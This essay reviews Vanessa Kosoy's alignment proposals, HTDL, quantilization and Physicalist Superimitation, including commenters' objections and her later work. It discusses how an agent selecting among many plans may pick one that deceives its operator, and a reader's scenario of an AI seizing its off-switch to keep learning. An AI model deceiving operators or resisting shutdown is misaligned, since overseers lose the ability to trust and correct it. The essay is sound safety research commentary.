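The agent gains most from comparing a moderate number of plans. If it compares too many, it becomes likely to find one that looks good only because it deceives the operator. The calculation depends heavily on the forecast of short-term risk. If the operator's real chance of failing within the hour is 1 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, comparing even ten plans could reduce the chance of success.

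Kosoy keeps the plans short because attempts at difficult tasks usually fail. Suppose an operator working alone has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding by the end of the month and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly believing that they have. If the agent chose among month-long plans that end with a report of success, two-thirds of them would be failures. Within one hour, the operator is much less likely to be deceived, so an improved forecast is more likely to be correct.

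Kosoy regards quantilization only as evidence that such an agent could exist. She defines the agent as one that maximises expected utility subject to the Hippocratic principle. This definition may allow better strategies. She gave a sketch instead of a full proof, and later noted that her first description wasn't entirely right and that she had a better one.

A commenter doubted that an agent could become superhuman by passing only through situations that people recognise as good, since chess programs win partly with moves that many people think are bad. Kosoy replied that the agent would keep finding short sequences of moves to positions that the user considers good but that the user would need luck to reach. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted program. She conceded that it might not compete with an unaligned AI, but thought it might be good enough.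 It probably would be good enough for a reactor, but one of her examples is building a defence against hostile AI, where falling behind matters more.

The commenter also worried that an agent with a goal of its own could reach it through many small steps, each of which a human might have taken. Kosoy explained that the agent doesn't pursue a long-term goal in this way, because it chooses each short plan based on the forecast the user makes when the plan ends. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that the approach then relies heavily on the forecasts.

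Another reader objected to the predictor that HTDL depends on. To help someone with research, it would have to anticipate ideas that the person hasn't had yet. The reader argued that a system can only do this by actively looking for useful thoughts, and that such a system might seize control of its off-switch to keep learning. Kosoy agreed that learning has to include choosing what to think about, and hoped to model this with her idea of letting the agent run programs as actions. She saw the danger the reader described as a malign hypothesis among the agent's initial beliefs. A proof could rule out such behaviour without naming it, just as a proof in cryptography covers attacks that nobody has listed. But HTDL doesn't yet have such a proof, so the objection still stands.

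### Inferring what the person wants

In both dialogic reinforcement learning and HTDL, the agent needs the advisor's help while it works. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a protocol without this requirement, called Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). The agent infers the goals of a person, whom Kosoy calls the user, from how they behave, and pursues those goals by its own methods. For example, a superimitator would infer that a reactor's operator wants a pure product and an intact reactor. It could then use a strategy that no operator would think of, whereas an imitator would run the reactor the way the operator does.

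Kosoy defines the agent's objective in four steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, identify all the agents in it.
2. Find the user among them, and drop the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user.

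She also sketches a version that infers the user's beliefs and bargains between the possible users. The steps define only what the agent should achieve, and nobody yet knows an efficient algorithm for achieving it.

The first step relies on two unfinished theories. One, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes which computations a universe is running, without giving any observer a special position. The other measures how well a computation's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal, and deducts points for complicated goals. The deduction is necessary because any behaviour perfectly fits the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Such a goal takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so it doesn't improve the score.

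For the second step, Kosoy imagines switching on the AI in a room with the user. The user sees everything the AI outputs, and the AI watches the user through a camera. The AI identifies the user as the one who, at first, influences it and responds to it most directly. The room must not contain any other agents, or the AI might serve the wrong one. The AI infers the user's goals only from what the user was like before it began to influence them, so it has nothing to gain by changing what they want. A control room with several operators working in shifts doesn't fit this description, and Kosoy leaves groups of users for later.

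Unlike DRL, PSI doesn't need anyone to take over the controls, supply a reward or approve a plan, and the agent can use actions the user would never take. But without an advisor to show it where the traps are, a PSI agent has to avoid them using its initial beliefs, so these have to be close enough to the user's. Kosoy notes that a difference between the agent's beliefs and the user's wouldn't matter in a world without traps. In the real world it does matter, "but perhaps not critically", and she may have to make more use of the beliefs that the agent infers from the user. I think this reliance on initial beliefs is PSI's greatest weakness compared with DRL, because it reintroduces the problem that delegation was meant to solve.

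Her argument that the agent and the user would come to share beliefs rests on an unproved conjecture that two physicalist agents will reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. Ordinary Bayesian agents may reach different conclusions under these conditions. For example, if Alice is much more influential than Bob, someone has more reason to simulate her experiences, so she has more reason than Bob to suspect that she is in a simulation. But if Alice watches Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her has to include him. A physicalist Bob would take this into account and consider the simulation about as likely as Alice does.

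Kosoy doubts that a copy too rough for the user to recognise themself in might be enough to deceive the AI, because the AI must be unable to tell the simulation from reality. If necessary, she would let the AI accept rough copies as the user too. Her argument also requires people to be agents of the physicalist kind, and it is unclear whether they are.

The third step also has problems. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions must be essentially the same if they make an ideal agent behave in exactly the same way. This is false as stated, though a revised version may be true. Even with perfect inference, the method would work perfectly only for an ideal user, whose behaviour the agent couldn't improve. With a real user, errors in the inferred goals might outweigh the benefit of the agent's better planning. Kosoy hopes that greater computing power will give the agent enough of an advantage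 to make up for these errors.

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent also can't assign negative value to running a computation, even if the user wants it never to run, for example because it simulates suffering. Kosoy thought the practical difference might be small, since the agent would have little reason to run such computations.

Other critics say that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that calling an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. If a person turns out to be better described as several agents, she would extend the theory. Her answer justifies starting with a simple model of people, but not giving a powerful AI goals based on that model.

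### What Kosoy is working on now

In 2023, Kosoy said PSI was still an informal idea. She planned to develop the general theory of agents first, then prove that PSI is aligned in toy models, and gradually make their assumptions more realistic before anyone built it.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three approaches to traps, and none of them involves delegation. Two would help agents plan better under uncertainty. The third, "expanding safety envelope", starts with actions that the designer knows to be safe and uses them to discover others. If the engineers know that 70 to 80 degrees is safe, measurements in that range might show that 82 is safe, and measurements at 82 might extend the range further. Kosoy would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent can discover this way. This approach doesn't need a human operator to take over, but the agent could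 never reach a safe range beyond a dangerous one unless it could predict from its current range that the other was safe. A DRL agent could reach it if the operator sometimes went there. Kosoy expects that with a rich set of hypotheses, the agent could establish the safety of new actions only approximately.

In a review of the article from around the start of 2025, Kosoy still treated PSI as a live proposal. She reported a possible solution to the restriction on values, which she called by far the biggest problem with infra-Bayesian physicalism and therefore with PSI. But the active projects she listed all concern the underlying theory, including languages for describing structured worlds, infra-Bayesian regret bounds, and rewards that the agent can't observe. Since then, she has published a paper on learners that may give several answers at once, and another with Alex Appel on regret bounds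 for hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified.

There is no sign that she returned to DRL, dialogic reinforcement learning or HTDL in 2025 or 2026. She never publicly rejected them, and in 2023 she still cited the Hippocratic principle as a safety property that might be achievable.
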